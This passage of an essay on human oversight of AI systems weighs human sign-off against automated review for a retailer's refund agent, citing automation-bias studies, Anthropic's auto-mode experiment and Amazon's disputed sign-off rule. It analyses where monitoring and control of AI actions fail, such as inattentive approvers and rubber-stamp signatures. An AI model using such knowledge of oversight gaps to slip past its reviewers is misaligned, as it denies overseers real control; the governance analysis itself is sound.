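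Anthropic also reported a more direct test of attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

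The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose company's data is at stake. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the result supported a decision to make auto mode the default. An independent replication would be valuable. Even so, the gap is too large to attribute entirely to bored testers.

The most useful figure for Pruitt is how little the testers would have added to auto mode. Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds almost nothing as a second check, even though people and software are very different kinds of reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that users personally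 review Claude's actions when they involve high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Those testers had stopped paying attention, but people who are paying attention can also go wrong because they trust the machine's advice, which is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from about 82% to about 45%.

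*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that a person and an AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

So Pruitt should ask what knowledge a human reviewer would add to Copilot's review of the refund rules. For example, someone who handled last year's Christmas complaints would remember the trouble with gift cards. An engineer who has never dealt with a customer may know less about refunds than the prompt contains. Whoever she chooses should write down an opinion before seeing Copilot's verdict, which should make it harder for a wrong verdict to sway them.

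### Who benefits from a person in the loop

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can make matters worse. Green's first objection is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. His second is that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that an official checks every result, and critics then argue about the official instead of whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

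In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a person with little control over an automated system, like that official, can absorb the blame for its failures as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft that automation normally flew. Public attention focused on their mistakes much more than on the design that had left them unprepared.

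The retailer could easily create its own crumple zone. Suppose a tenth of the refund agent's conversations end in a refusal, and a single employee has to confirm every refusal before the customer sees it. That's 5,000 refusals in an eight-hour shift, or less than six seconds each. When a customer later complains about a wrongful refusal, the log will contain the employee's name, and the retailer can truthfully tell the customer that a person reviewed the decision. But the employee didn't choose the model or the volume, and couldn't have read the conversation in the time available.

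Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public should then be able to review that justification, and the agency should need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm. This is still an approval before production, but with more evidence and a more public decision than most systems get. Green's argument is much stronger against the employee with six seconds than against Pruitt, who spent weeks on one decision.

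### What a signature does besides catching faults

Even if Pruitt is no better than Copilot at finding mistakes, her signature on the refund agent's approval is still useful. It establishes who must answer for the decision, so an auditor or an injured customer's lawyer doesn't have to trace it through a chain of engineers who each did a small part. It also gives somebody the power to refuse. When the head of fraud prevention worried about Christmas, a specific person had to respond before the agent could go live. Finally, it determines whom staff must tell when something goes wrong, which matters because a review trigger is of little use if the alarm goes to a shared inbox.

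These benefits justify a signature for each system or class of changes, but not for every change. A second signature on prompt 4.3 doesn't clarify who is responsible for the refund agent, and may make it less clear.

Elish's objection also limits this defence, since naming someone is fair only if they have some control. If Pruitt had no budget and no power to stop the agent, the retailer would have named someone to blame without putting anyone in charge.

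The experiments don't show how well senior officials decide, because the participants made many small decisions quickly. An authorizing official may sign only a few approvals a month and read a full report before each one. Fewer decisions and more time probably produce better judgement, but that is an inference. An executive who signs whatever the team sends up may be no more careful than someone clicking through prompts.

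### When sign-off is real

A sign-off is real when the approver understands the decision, has time for it, can see the evidence, can refuse without being punished, and has to deal with the result. An outsider can't observe what the approver was thinking, but a missing condition tends to leave a sign.

| Condition | What the approver needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough knowledge to predict how the system could fail | The approver passes a file in which someone has planted a serious fault |
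| Time | Long enough to read the file and ask questions | The approval comes minutes after a 40-page report, or the day's approvals would take longer to read than the day lasted |
| Access to the evidence | The full reports, including the failed attempts | The access log shows that the approver never opened them, or staff sent only a slide |
| Power to refuse | No penalty for saying no, and no one who can quietly go around them | The company announces the launch date before the decision, or takes a refused file to another approver |
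| Consequences | A duty to explain failures and repair them | The approver first hears of a serious failure from a customer or a journalist |

To be competent, Pruitt should be able to look at the report on prompt 4.1, which wrongly refused two customers in 1,000, and see that this would mean wrongly refusing about 100 people a day in production. She doesn't have to understand how a language model works, but if she approved an unlabelled copy of that report, she would need training or a better adviser.

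An auditor should look more closely at an approver who has never refused a file. By the rule of three, 60 approvals in a row suggest that the approver refuses fewer than 5% of files. That could be because reviewers send weak files back before they reach the approver, so the auditor should also check whether the approver has added conditions or asked questions that led to another test. If the approver has done neither, the signature probably isn't changing anything.

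The retailer should judge Pruitt on whether her decision was reasonable given the evidence, and penalize her only for ignoring that evidence or failing to ask for it. If it dismissed her for any loss, her successor would refuse everything or find ways to avoid signing. The retailer can still require her to explain a reasonable decision that went badly and to fix what she can.

### A week with 935 approvals

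In the earlier example, an automated reviewer passed 935 of 1,000 proposed changes, including four harmful ones. Suppose those 935 changes arrive in one week and the retailer also wants a person to approve each one. At 10 minutes per change, this takes about 156 hours, a week's work for nearly four full-time employees. One person spending a full 40-hour week on approvals would have about 2.6 minutes per change.

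The reviewer also has to stay alert for something rare, since only one change in 234 is harmful. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each change and catches half of the harmful ones would find one for every 78 hours of reading. A reviewer who rushes and catches only a tenth of them would need about 100 hours to find each one, so rushing lets more harmful changes through and takes longer for each one caught.

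The retailer can hire more reviewers, accept less thorough reviews, or stop requiring human approval for some changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviews gradually became less thorough, and the company then began to use AI review and automatic approval for some pull requests. The researchers recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read.

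### The case for dropping routine approvals

Codacy's *Code Review Is Dead* argues that automated checks should release routine changes and that people should concentrate on risky ones. Codacy sells such checks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. A fixed rule checks every change equally thoroughly, and its log records which tests ran. When a tired reviewer just clicks "approve", the click adds delay and almost no information, and it may do harm by making others believe that somebody looked at the change.

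Waiting for a person's approval can also cause harm. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss defends letting a rule merge a minor update to outside software at three in the morning if the update passes the tests. Otherwise, the update may wait six weeks until someone approves it without reading it, and if it fixes a security weakness, the system stays exposed meanwhile.

The strongest part of the case is that unnecessary approvals use up the attention that necessary ones need. If a reviewer sees 930 greetings and typo corrections before the change that removes the refund limit, they will probably treat that change like the others. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests how quickly this happens.

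For changes that the retailer can easily reverse, quick detection can also reduce losses more than careful reading. Under the earlier assumption, a harmful edit to the greetings costs $2,000 a day for a week, or $14,000. At the rates above, a careful reviewer would spend 78 hours to prevent one such loss. An alarm that detected every bad edit within a day would cut each loss to $2,000.

The main objection is that people learn from reviewing each other's work, as well as finding faults in it. If nobody reads the routine changes for a year, nobody may understand the code when it breaks. The retailer can reduce this problem by having staff read a sample after release, when they are under no pressure to approve it. But that is too late for a change that does lasting harm on the first day, such as one that publishes customers' addresses.

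On balance, the case succeeds for changes whose harm would be small, quickly visible and easy to undo. Someone with the authority has to decide which changes those are, as Pruitt did for the greetings. The history should also show that a rule merged the change. Voss points out that a careful review, a thoughtless click and an automatic merge can all leave the same "approved" mark, which auditors then read as considered judgement.

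### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, an outage of about six hours kept customers from checking out or seeing prices on Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week. The newspaper then reported that AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from someone more senior. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) traces this to an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology.

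Amazon denies the report that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports indicate that Amazon did tighten its controls. Roytburg recounts that CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation for each change. Such a rule would not contradict Amazon's denial, because it depends on which system an engineer is changing, not on whether they used AI. The narrower claim that Amazon required senior sign-off for AI-assisted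 changes remains disputed.

Senior sign-off might not have prevented the incident Amazon describes. It would have helped if the senior engineer had known the wiki was out of date or had asked where the advice came from. Amazon blames its systems for letting one engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. If that's right, a limit on how far a single change can spread would have been more useful than another signature.

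A rule based on AI use would also be hard to sustain. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of changes, so senior engineers would have had to sign almost everything. They would soon have had about as little time for each change as the reviewer with 935 changes.

### Dividing the work by risk

The retailer should therefore sort changes by what could go wrong, much as Canada matches its approvers to the impact of a system. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

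| Who releases the change | Which changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Automated gates and Copilot | Any harm would be small, visible within a day and easy to reverse | New wording for greetings and delivery answers |
| A reviewer who reads the change | The change should keep the agent within its approval, but a mistake could take it outside | Repairs to the payment code that leave the limits alone; changes to tests, dependency files or Copilot's instructions |
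| Pruitt | The change alters the terms of the approval or its risk, within her delegation | New refund rules; customers who write in Spanish; a replacement model |
| The chief executive | The expected loss exceeds Pruitt's delegation | A refund limit of $1,000 |

The reviewer only confirms that a change stays within a risk that Pruitt has already accepted, and sends it to her if it doesn't.

Codacy also has people approve changes to payments, outside software and AI agents' instructions. It is stricter on outside software than Voss, who would merge minor updates automatically under a rule. Pruitt should follow Codacy for now, because Copilot might not examine dependency files at all. Once the retailer has tests that would catch a bad update, she could relax this requirement for updates that don't touch payments.

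Suppose this sorting sends 800 of the week's 935 changes through the automated gates, 130 to a reviewer and five to senior officials. One full-time reviewer would then have about 18 minutes for each change instead of 2.6. But if the four harmful changes were spread evenly, about three would be among the 800 that nobody reads before release. Sorting doesn't reduce the number of harmful changes, so it makes sense only if those three can't do much damage. The retailer therefore has to define the first group by how much harm its changes could do.

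The sorting therefore needs protection from hurried authors and from software that misjudges risk. The retailer could sort by file path first and send anything unfamiliar to a reviewer. Anyone should be able to move a change up a level, but moving one down should require a written reason from someone other than its author.
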